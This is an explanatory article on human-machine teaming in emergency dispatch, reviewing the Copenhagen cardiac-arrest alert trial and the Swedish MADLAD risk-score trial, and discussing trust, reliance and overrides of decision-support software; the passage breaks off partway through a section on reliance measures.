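# Human-machine teaming in emergency response: how resilience is measured and where automated decision support fails

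## What do people and software each do in an emergency service?

Human-machine teaming in emergency response is the shared work of emergency staff and software that helps to question callers, flag dangerous calls, rank waiting patients, choose vehicles or search an area. Much of this software is decision support, which gives a person an alert, score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Some of it acts on its own. The people and software that carry out a task together form a joint team, which can perform quite differently from either part alone.

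Two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, tested software on real calls in working dispatch centres. But most measures of how a team of people and software copes when the software fails come from laboratory tasks outside the emergency services, and it is uncertain how far those results apply to emergency work.

### A call about a collapsed person

Suppose a man collapses at home and his wife dials the emergency number. In London an operator asks which service she needs and puts her through to the ambulance service. A call-taker then asks where the emergency is, what has happened, whether the patient is awake and breathing, and what number to ring back, according to London Ambulance Service's *What happens when you call 999*. In Copenhagen the police answer first and confer with the medical staff before the medical questions begin. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher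 Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this conference took about 15 seconds on average in the calls it examined.

The call-taker questions the caller and sets a priority, and the dispatcher sends the vehicles. According to *Emergency Operations Centre*, an RCEMLearning teaching page for emergency doctors, most British ambulance trusts separate these roles, but some combine them. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, do both jobs. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two Swedish centres, where two or three nurses take the calls and one ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. Staff in both roles use computer-aided dispatch, the central software that records incidents, shows vehicles and their status, and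 in some versions proposes or makes assignments.

The call-taker first needs enough information to send somebody. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, timed the steps in 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service from 2019 and 2020. Getting the location and contact details took a median of 36 seconds. The call-takers used the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a set of standard scripts for questioning callers, setting a priority and giving instructions until the crew arrives. For a collapsed person, the most important questions are whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the call-taker treats the case as a cardiac arrest, in which the heart no longer pumps blood, and starts to explain cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

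Cardiac arrest is difficult to recognise by telephone, and call staff miss up to 25% of cases, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from patterns in past calls, analyses the conversation alongside the dispatcher. It updates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, and a warning can appear on the dispatcher's main screen once the probability passes a set threshold. During the trial, dispatchers could ignore the warning, but those who acted on it had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

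Once the arrest is recognised, the caller has to do the physical work, guided by telephone. In the Scottish calls, a median of 151 seconds passed between recognition and the first chest compression. Measured from each instruction, callers took a median of 40 seconds to get the patient flat on their back and 50 seconds to begin compressions. Getting the patient flat took a median of 136 seconds when callers worried that the patient was too heavy, compared with 33 seconds in the other calls. Poor lines and other communication problems occurred in 48% of calls. The sample includes only calls in which the call-taker gave CPR instructions, so it leaves out arrests that nobody recognised.

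The dispatcher usually chooses the nearest available ambulance, according to *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026). *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts two ways to decide which ambulance is nearest. One assigns each address to a fixed territory, and the other, used in Hong Kong, picks the shortest predicted travel time. Fixed territories work badly near their boundaries, and a travel forecast can change while the ambulance is on the road. The dispatcher can send a second ambulance as a backup, but that vehicle is then unavailable to the next patient.

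The crew receives the details by radio and on a mobile data terminal, a screen in the vehicle that shows information from the dispatch software. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, and 19 described information getting worse as it passed from caller to dispatch to crew. One worked with a dispatch system that labels every injury, from a hurt toe to an amputation, "injury major". The same clinician had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Crews learn to assess every patient for themselves when they arrive, regardless of what the screen shows.

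### What each kind of software produces

Rule-based question protocols are the oldest and simplest kind of decision support. People wrote the rules, and the same answers always lead to the same result. The Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System, one of two systems approved in the United Kingdom, produces a code, such as 06E01 for ineffective breathing, with a priority and a recommended response time. The other, NHS Pathways, starts with the questions that identify life-threatening problems. The Swedish nurses use a protocol that their own service developed. It leads to a response with lights and sirens, a non-emergency ambulance, or a referral to care without an ambulance.

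A machine-learning alert warns the dispatcher about one condition in one call. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the two steps of the Copenhagen model. One program turns the call's audio into text, and another classifies the text as a probable cardiac arrest or not. The dispatcher gets the warning without an explanation. The model uses only the conversation, so its output depends partly on the questions the dispatcher asks.

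Risk scores compare patients with one another. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) trained models on dispatch and ambulance records from one Swedish region to predict hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. The version in the 2026 trial estimates four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew first examines the patient, transport with lights and sirens, treatment before hospital, and admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. It combines them with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Of its 2,367 input variables, 1,432 are words or word pairs from the free-text notes and 861 are answers in the question protocol, so a nurse has heard and entered nearly all the information it uses. These centres use the tool only to rank low-priority patients waiting for the next free ambulance, so the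 collapsed man would never receive a score, although the others may well be waiting because an ambulance went to him.

In automatic vehicle assignment, software issues an order to a particular ambulance. NHS England's (2024) specification for ambulance dispatch software requires systems to automatically send the nearest available ambulance to calls in Categories 1 and 2, the two most urgent. This is a buyer's requirement and does not prove that any service works this way.

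Voice agents are programs that hold a spoken conversation with the caller in place of a call-taker. One field clinician whom Hou and colleagues interviewed complained that AI tools designed to interpret what callers mean end up asking a few very basic questions. This is one person's impression rather than a measurement of how the tools perform.

In a search, drones and ground robots carry cameras and other sensors into areas that people cannot cover quickly, and a person or a program then examines the images. Drones can also bring bystanders at a cardiac arrest a defibrillator, which gives an electric shock to restore a normal heart rhythm.

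### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to compare automated systems. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage separately and to any degree, from a little help to full control. For example, one dispatch program might list the three closest ambulances, while another sends the closest without a dispatcher's approval. Both automate the choice of a vehicle, but the second automates it much further.

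| Software | Stage at which it works | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Question protocol | Gathering and analysing; the priority code also points to an action | Ask the questions and interpret the answers |
| Machine-learning alert | Analysing | Decide whether to act on the warning; instruct the caller |
| Risk score | Analysing; close to choosing when the screen marks one patient | Confer and send the ambulance |
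| Automatic vehicle assignment | Choosing, and carrying out if it sends the order itself | Watch for bad assignments and correct them |
| Voice agent | Gathering, sometimes analysing | Take over calls that it cannot finish |
| Search drone or robot | Gathering, sometimes analysing | Judge the findings and reach the person |
| Delivery drone | Carrying out | Use the defibrillator |

In practice, the work does not divide as neatly as the stages suggest. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of the staff who send specialist critical care teams, distinguishes the clinical judgement of whether a patient could benefit from the operational judgement of whether a team can get there. Staff make both judgements together, because where their teams are affects how ill the next patient must be to get one. If a score covers only the clinical judgement, staff still have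 to work out the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves made clear that automation changes people's work and does not simply take some of it away.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Three measures describe how well a person or a system detects a condition. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, and it depends heavily on how rare the condition is.

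The three diverged widely in Copenhagen, where Blomberg and colleagues compared the model with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about cardiac arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The difference in specificity is about two percentage points. But only about one call in 150 was a cardiac arrest, and the model raised false alerts on 2.6% of all the other calls. That made roughly 4,400 false alerts and about 940 true ones, so more than four in five of the warnings a dispatcher sees from this model are false.

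Even a full set of such figures measures only the model's own performance. In the trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not see them. An alert can help only if the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the arrest or recognised it later. A highly sensitive model therefore adds very little if it finds the same arrests as the dispatchers, and a less sensitive one might add more by finding unusual arrests that they miss.

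The dispatcher also has to act on the alert. Trust is a person's attitude towards the software, or how far they expect it to help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with its output, whether they accept, check or reject it. The two often go together, but a dispatcher who has little trust in an alert may still follow it because sending an ambulance unnecessarily seems the smaller mistake. Recognising the emergency is only one step in the call, and an alert cannot help a frightened caller move a heavy man off a bed.

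For these reasons, many researchers treat people and their tools as a single unit, a joint cognitive system. *Modeling an incident management team as a joint cognitive system* (Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. In such a system, people work with technological tools and change what the whole system does to keep control of a situation. An analysis covers the agents (human and machine), the demands they face, and the artefacts that represent or manipulate the world they work in. In the call about the collapsed man, the agents include the call-taker, the dispatcher and the alert model. The demands come from a patient without circulation and a caller who has never done CPR. The question script and the map of ambulances are artefacts.

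Son and colleagues applied the idea to incident management teams, which form for a large emergency such as a hurricane and direct the response from a temporary command post. They observed two training courses in Texas in 2017 and described the team's work as a loop. The operations section notices an event in the field. The planning section turns reports into a picture of the situation and drafts a plan, which the command section approves. The operations section then acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. The loop runs at several levels at once, from the whole team down to a single responder.

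In one of the study's exercises, about an aircraft crash, a field observer telephoned a report to the head of the information and intelligence unit. The unit head wrote it down on paper, discussed it with a colleague, made photocopies and took them to five other people. This took 11 minutes and 58 seconds and involved eight exchanges between people in eight roles. A better computer on any one desk would probably have saved little of that time. The study helps to show where the boundary of a joint team lies, but because the tools in these exercises were telephones, paper, white boards and ordinary computers, it offers no evidence on how people treat a machine's advice.

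The same boundary applies when something breaks. Robustness means maintaining performance through a disturbance. Resilience is the capacity to adapt to and recover from conditions that the team was not prepared for. Authors differ on whether robustness is part of resilience; Son, Peres and Sasangohar count it as a feature of resilience in *Conceptualizing Multiagency Emergency Management System as Joint Cognitive System*. In Copenhagen, for example, downtime kept the alert model from processing about a quarter of the calls during the trial period. If dispatchers recognise as many arrests without the model as with it, the joint team is robust to that failure. If recognition falls and the staff then find a new way to identify the arrests they are missing, the team has shown resilience.

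## Do dispatchers decide better when software advises them?

The two randomised trials of machine-learning advice for dispatchers found a modest benefit at best. In Copenhagen, warnings of cardiac arrest made no clear difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised, or how quickly. In central Sweden, a risk score helped staff pick the sicker of the waiting patients somewhat more often, but the result barely reached statistical significance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched six databases up to 8 August 2026 and found 18 relevant studies, only these two of them randomised trials. The search covered work published since 2021 and excluded conference papers and preprints, so it could have missed a very recent trial.

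### The Copenhagen trial

Before the Copenhagen trial, the model had outperformed dispatchers on recorded calls. It detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests in 108,607 calls, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. It was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. In the trial, Blomberg and colleagues ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019 to test whether its warnings helped dispatchers recognise more arrests.

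Each time the model flagged an eligible call, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. The warning appeared on the dispatcher's screen in one group, while in the other the system recorded the time of the warning but hid it. The researchers later checked the calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. Trained evaluators, who did not know each call's group, worked out when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest and when CPR instructions began.

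The model flagged 5,847 calls, and 5,242 of them entered the trial. The final comparison included only 654 of these, or about one in eight. Most of the others were false alarms, meaning that the registry had no record of a cardiac arrest. The researchers also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, requests for help from the police, arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, and calls in which somebody had started CPR before phoning. They had set these rules in advance. Excluding false alarms makes sense for measuring how many arrests dispatchers recognise, but it means that the main result doesn't show how false warnings affected the dispatchers' work.

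Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the warnings and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The published paper has some slips in these figures, including a table that gives 93.7% for the group with warnings and a sentence that swaps 296 and 304, but the fractions above agree with the rest of its text.

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Blomberg and colleagues give a P value of .15, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warnings had no effect. A standard chi-squared test on the two fractions gives about .23. Both values are well above .05, the usual limit for statistical significance. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points worse with the warnings to 6.8 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit.

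The warnings did not make the dispatchers faster either. Both groups took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest. They recognised it about 20 seconds after a warning appeared, or about 22 seconds after a hidden warning would have appeared. They started CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with warnings and 61.9% without, after about two and a half minutes in both groups.

Some later accounts make the trial sound like a success. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* cites the 93.1% and 90.5% as having "further validated" the software, although the difference was not significant. It also gives the trial's size as 169,049 calls, the number the model processed, rather than the 5,242 the researchers randomised.

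### How much could the warnings have helped?

The trial left dispatchers little room to improve. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help. They recognised 77.5% of all arrests in the calls that the model processed. The model therefore seems to detect mostly the arrests that dispatchers find easier to recognise.

Even if every dispatcher had followed every warning, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 points, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study, and calculated that they needed 356 calls in each group. Half the maximum gain, just under 5 points, would have reached statistical significance in only about two out of three trials of this size.

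The model and the dispatchers probably struggle with the same calls because both depend on what the caller says. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, and a dominant finding was that it is difficult to judge the patient's breathing. Some patients keep gasping after the heart has stopped, and a caller may describe this as breathing. In 54% of the arrests that dispatchers missed in one of the studies, callers had given contradictory information about whether the patient was conscious.

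The Copenhagen model made similar mistakes. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined its errors in the same period of live use. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. These are the calls on which a dispatcher most needs help.

The model flagged 22 arrests that dispatchers in the warning group never recognised. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the warnings and should have had more training beforehand. Non-compliance explains why the warnings failed to help in those 22 calls, but in most of the others there was nothing left to improve. Dispatchers recognised 296 arrests after a warning, at almost the same pace as colleagues who saw no warnings, and it is impossible to tell from the figures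 how many of those they would have recognised without one.

The design may also have hidden some of the effect. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they could have learned from the warnings and then done better in the calls without them. Randomising the dispatchers instead of the calls can avoid this. *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, a Danish trial of video calls rather than advisory software, used this approach with two groups of 10 dispatchers. With so few people, though, one unusually good dispatcher can affect the result for a whole group.

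### What it would cost to follow every warning

Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the warnings, because more than four in five were false. This proportion depends heavily on how rare cardiac arrest is. Before any warning, the odds that a call is an arrest are about 1 to 151. A warning is about 33 times as likely in an arrest as in another call, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 4.6, or a probability of 17.8%.

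The same calculation explains why dispatchers' suspicions of an arrest are correct more often than the model's warnings. Dispatchers recognise 77.5% of arrests and wrongly suspect one in 0.4% of other calls, so they are about 194 times as likely to suspect an arrest when there is one. That raises the odds of an arrest to slightly better than even, and 55.8% of their suspicions are correct. For half of the model's warnings to be correct at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 97.4% to about 99.4%.

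Over the 16 months, the screens showed warnings in 2,581 calls, or about five a day across the whole centre, and about one of the five was true. An individual dispatcher would rarely have seen a true warning, which makes it hard to learn from experience how useful the warnings are.

Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every warning. They would have recognised another 54 arrests, 22 in the warning group and 32 in the other. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% on the total of 56,449 and about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The other 2,764 false warnings would not have changed the number of ambulances, since dispatchers had already sent those patients the same response as for an arrest, presumably because the patients sounded seriously ill.

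Whether the policy justifies the extra ambulance use depends on how many ambulances a service has to spare. The estimate includes only the number of vehicles, not any harm to patients who would have waited longer for one. The same policy would probably put much more strain on a service that is already short of ambulances.

### The Swedish trial

Spangler and colleagues ran a trial, MADLAD, on ambulance shortages. It covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients needed it. *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), the trial's protocol, describes such patients as often elderly, with symptoms that do not point to any one illness. The trial ran at two dispatch centres, which serve about 499,000 people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. One centre joined in February 2021 and the other in June 2024, and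 the trial ended in December 2024.

The dispatcher ticked the patients competing for the ambulance and pressed a button to compare them. A server calculated a risk score for each patient and either showed or hid the result at random. When the result was shown, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model was more confident and in orange if it was less so. Whether or not the result was shown, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance. Spangler and colleagues encouraged staff to follow the ranking but did not require it.

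Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases in which something other than the patients' medical condition affected the choice, such as one patient being much closer to the ambulance, lying outdoors in the cold, or already having medical staff with them. This makes the comparison cleaner, but dispatchers often have to weigh such things in practice, and the trial does not show whether the score helps them then.

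The researchers judged which patient was sickest using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS 2), a common measure that gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness. A higher total means a sicker patient. Ambulance crews took the measurements when they arrived, without knowing which group the patient was in. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score. Ties also counted as correct.

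Staff made the correct choice in 68.3% of cases with the risk score and 62.5% without it, across 1,245 situations. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, which is more than half because of the ties. Staff therefore did 12.6 percentage points better than chance with the software, but only 6.8 points better without it. The software led to about one more correct choice in every 17 situations.

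The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score as without it (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect).

Another planned comparison gave a similar result using the outcomes the model was trained to predict, such as urgent transport and hospital admission, instead of NEWS. At the first centre, the ambulance went to the patient who did worst on these outcomes in 69.6% of situations with the score and 63.0% without it. The average difference in NEWS between patients who got the first ambulance and those who waited was also larger with the score, at 1.08 points compared with 0.62, but the increase was not statistically significant.

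The score may also have saved time. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds when staff saw the score and 202 seconds when they did not. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

### How reliable is the Swedish result?

Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it left them with less data. Even 1,500 situations looks too few. They expected an increase from 65.3% to 70.3%, and by the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,370 situations in each group, or 2,740 in total.

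Missing measurements add further uncertainty. Crews had failed to record 11% to 14% of the values for each vital sign, and the researchers used hospital records to reduce the gaps to less than 5%. They filled in the rest by multiple imputation, in which a program estimates plausible values from the other records, repeats this several times with random variation, and pools the results. The variation depends on a seed, an arbitrary number that starts the random number generator. Spangler and colleagues found that changing the seed alone could determine whether the main result was statistically significant. Their published P value of .047 is therefore a poor basis for a yes-or-no verdict, and they ask readers not to use it as one.

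Some dispatchers also seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. Of 1,845 comparisons, the researchers excluded 350, nearly all because the dispatcher ran another comparison with the same patients before sending anyone an ambulance. In 200 of the 350, the server had hidden the score. The researchers had expected repeated comparisons and programmed the server to keep those with the same patients in the same group, but a dispatcher could get a new random assignment by adding another patient.

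After all exclusions, 660 situations remained in the group with the score and 585 in the group without it. The patients in the two groups were similar, and Spangler and colleagues think the imbalance is unlikely to have biased the result. Lee and colleagues, however, rate the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial, although only one reviewer made these ratings. If dispatchers were repeating comparisons to see the score, at least some of them wanted the advice.

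The choice of NEWS is also questionable. The researchers chose it partly to avoid giving either the model or the staff an unfair advantage, since they had not trained the model to predict it. But they had set the weights in the combined risk score so that the score would behave like NEWS in past data. The model also tended to favour patients with breathing difficulties or fever more than the dispatchers did, and both can raise NEWS directly. A nurse who sent the first ambulance to somebody in severe pain with normal vital signs would have counted as wrong, even if most doctors agreed with her.

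### When staff followed the score and when they overrode it

The Swedish staff sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the score, and in 54.0% when they could not. Showing the score therefore seems to have changed the decision in about a quarter of situations.

Staff made the correct choice in 68.3% of situations. Spangler and colleagues estimate that they would have done so in 72.2% if they had always followed the score. Staff overrode it about 126 times, and following it in those cases would have led to about 26 more correct choices. The researchers made this estimate after the trial, and it depends on NEWS as the measure of who was sickest. Still, it suggests that staff rejecting correct output (under-reliance) was a bigger problem in this trial than over-reliance.

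Staff could have used the coloured marker to judge when to rely on the score. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of situations marked red and 67.4% of those marked orange, but staff followed it almost equally often in both, 81.7% of the time for red and 80.3% for orange. Their trust was poorly calibrated in this respect, because they relied on the model barely more when it was more likely to be right.

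The researchers then calculated that staff would have been correct 71.8% of the time if they had followed every red marking and used their own judgement for the orange ones. This is almost as good as following the score every time, so overriding orange markings reduced accuracy very little on average, and most of the loss came from overriding red ones. It is unclear why the marker had no effect. Staff may have read red as a sign of how urgent the patient was rather than how certain the model was, but the trial did not test this.

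Staff may also have gradually lost interest in the advice. The odds that they followed it fell by an estimated 2% a month, with a confidence interval that just includes no change. Spangler and colleagues treat this as no evidence of a trend. But over the 46-month trial, a real decline of 2% a month would have reduced the odds by about 60%, so it would be worth watching for in any service that uses such a tool for years.

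### Did one trial succeed where the other failed?

| | Copenhagen | Central Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which patient gets the next ambulance? |
| When advice appears | During the call, without a request | When the dispatcher asks for it |
| Cases analysed | 654 arrests | 1,245 situations |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
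| Result of following wrong advice | An unnecessary emergency response | A sicker patient waits longer |

The Swedish and Danish results are too similar to conclude that only the Swedish software worked. Expressed as an odds ratio, the Copenhagen result is about 1.42, higher than the Swedish 1.28. It is also much less certain, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.5, because dispatchers missed only 54 arrests in total. Both trials are compatible with a small benefit, and the Copenhagen trial is also compatible with no benefit.

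Advice may nevertheless be more useful for the Swedish decision, because the dispatcher had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the score did not require any extra vehicles. In Copenhagen, following a warning could mean sending an ambulance and a physician to a patient who was probably not in cardiac arrest.

The Swedish staff's choices also differed from their software's much more often. Without seeing the score, staff chose the top-ranked patient only slightly more often than they would have by picking at random. The model's ability to tell patients apart was modest, ranging from 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the outcome, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But staff found the choice so difficult that even this model could improve on their decisions. The more accurate Copenhagen model could help much less because the dispatchers already recognised most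 of the arrests it detected.

Spangler and colleagues suggest that such a tool might help more where staff have less medical training than the nurses in their study. This is plausible, but the evidence on cardiac arrest gives it little support. Kirby and colleagues cite an earlier review that found dispatchers' level of education made no difference to how accurately they recognised arrests.

### Other recent studies

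Most other research tests software on past records, with no dispatcher using it. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found, 11 developed a model and tested it on data from the same source, and none of these checked it on independent data. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, another review, also found that few researchers had evaluated dispatch software prospectively, by following its use as it happens.

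In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,980 calls to the dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway. The model combines the words of the call with hospital records and prescriptions, which dispatchers do not normally see. This extra information could help it avoid the problem in Copenhagen.

The researchers tested the model separately on cases the staff had got wrong. It identified 9 of 14 strokes they had missed and correctly ruled out a stroke in 9 of 41 cases where they had wrongly suspected one. This is a better test of what a model might add than its overall accuracy, but the numbers are very small, and no dispatcher used the model during a call.

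Its false alarms would also be a serious problem. The model detected 81.0% of strokes, with a specificity of 79.6%, in a sample where 23% of the calls were about strokes. More than half of its alerts were correct. If only one call in 100 were about a stroke, about 4% of its alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the alert threshold, and a higher one would reduce the false alarms but miss more strokes.

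Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) also used past records in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*. They developed a model that uses dispatchers' written notes to predict which patients are at high risk, and tested it on data from a later period. Such a test can show whether a model stays accurate over time, but not whether it improves decisions, because a dispatcher might ignore its advice or already know what it predicts.

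Some studies compare software with dispatchers directly. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* describes a program that gives CPR instructions. In a test against recordings of real American emergency calls, the program did better than the dispatchers in every comparison, including on how deep and fast compressions should be. The test does not show how well the program and dispatchers would work together.

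### Survival and software failures

Neither trial was designed to show whether the software saves lives. Blomberg and colleagues report that 31.8% of patients regained a pulse with warnings and 28.9% without, but they did not analyse this as an outcome or report survival. Their trial was too small to have much chance of detecting a difference in survival. The gain in recognition, if real, was about eight arrests. Kirby and colleagues put survival to hospital discharge after a cardiac arrest at 11.7% in Europe, and at that rate about one of those eight patients would survive. The Swedish trial counted deaths within 30 days only as part of its combined measure. Its monitoring committee identified no safety incidents.

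The trials also report very little about what happens when the software fails, even though the Copenhagen model didn't process about a quarter of the centre's 226,130 calls because its servers were too small for the workload and went down. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime was spread randomly over the day and among the dispatchers, and affected arrests and other calls equally. They could therefore have compared how well dispatchers recognised arrests with and without the system running, but they report no such comparison.

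Even that comparison would have been of limited use for predicting how a software failure would affect a service that relies on the software every day. During the trial, a dispatcher who saw no warning could not tell whether the model had found nothing, the system had hidden its warning, or the servers were down, so it would have been unwise to assume the patient was safe. Dispatchers who see every warning for several years might start making that assumption, and then miss more cardiac arrests when the system stops without their noticing.

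The Swedish trial offers some indirect evidence on whether staff lose their skills when they use the software. Their odds of choosing correctly without the score stayed about the same from month to month, so there was no sign that the software had made them worse at deciding alone. But the estimate is imprecise over nearly four years, and staff still made almost half of the trial's decisions without the score, which gave them much more practice than they would get if they always had it.

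## When do dispatchers and crews follow the software, and when do they override it?

Dispatchers seem to use software more readily in simple cases than in complex ones, and they have good reasons for at least some of their overrides. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the two trials. It comes mainly from one study of how dispatchers use automatic vehicle assignment and a few sets of interviews, including one with ambulance clinicians about tools that don't exist yet.

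### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on trust in automated systems builds on *Trust in Automation* (2004) by John Lee and Katrina See. They argue that trust matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Dispatchers need trust because they cannot check every recommendation before acting on it. They have to send an ambulance before anybody knows for certain what is wrong with the patient.

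According to Lee and See, people judge a system by how well it performs, how it works and why it was built. Anyone can read the rules of a question protocol, but the Copenhagen alert comes without an explanation, so dispatchers can judge it only by its record. A system's purpose can also cause distrust that better accuracy would not remove. For example, some American ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues feared that services would adopt AI as a cheap substitute for their expertise.

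People are more likely to follow software they trust, but they weigh that trust against their confidence in themselves. A nurse with 20 years' experience may trust a risk score and still prefer her own judgement. Time, effort and workplace rules also affect whether she uses the score.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in the software and what the software can do. Lee and See add a finer measure, resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the software's ability changes. The Swedish dispatchers showed poor resolution when they treated the red and orange markers almost alike.

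Poorly calibrated trust can last a long time because people learn how good a system is mostly by using it. Someone who stops using it gets little new evidence, even if the developers have since fixed the fault. For example, a dispatcher who always picks the vehicle by hand in complicated incidents will not find out how well the software would have done.

### Why trust and behaviour can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. One widely used scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, asks people to rate 12 statements about a system, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. People give a general opinion, often after the work is over, but their reliance on the system varies from case to case. A dispatcher who rates the software highly may still reject a recommendation because of something the caller has just said.

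People also follow systems they doubt. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, one dispatcher said staff are always told they are within acceptable limits if they follow the protocol: "So, in a way, it becomes your lifeline." Complaints are part of the job, and following the protocol gives dispatchers a defence whether or not they think it is right.

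Most of the dispatchers in that study also thought it acceptable to send too much help to avoid sending too little. One recalled a supervisor saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance". Under such conditions, staff would probably accept a recommendation to send more help much more readily than one to send less, even if both were equally accurate. Fear of blame does not explain everything, though, since dispatchers in Copenhagen failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests despite a correct warning.

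A new AI tool may not offer the same protection from liability as an official protocol. Nine of the 25 clinicians in the American interviews raised the question of who is liable when AI contributes to a bad outcome, and one expected to be held personally responsible for following a wrong recommendation. Someone could therefore follow a protocol they doubt but reject an AI tool they believe is more accurate.

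*To explain or not to explain?*, which discusses a cardiac arrest alert for dispatchers, argues that an alert's design can also prevent dispatchers from calibrating their trust in the software. The software either raises an alert or doesn't, and every alert looks equally certain. Without an explanation or an estimate of confidence, dispatchers have nothing more to help them decide when to defer to it. The article concludes that this changes the software's role, because it can have an effect only if dispatchers give up much of their autonomy. The criticism is reasonable, although the Swedish trial's coloured markers suggest that indicating confidence is not enough by itself.

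### Telling good overrides from bad ones

An override rate alone doesn't show whether dispatchers are using good judgement. Those who reject 30% of recommendations may be catching the software's mistakes or ignoring good advice. A high agreement rate is also ambiguous, because people often make the choice the software recommends without being influenced by it. The Swedish staff, for example, often chose the top-ranked patient even when they could not see the ranking.

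Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that deal with this problem. The person first makes a decision alone, then sees the software's advice, and then makes a final decision. The measures use only the cases in which one of them was right at first and the other was wrong:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases that the person corrected, out of those in which the person was first wrong and the software was right.
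- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those in which the person was first right and the software was wrong.

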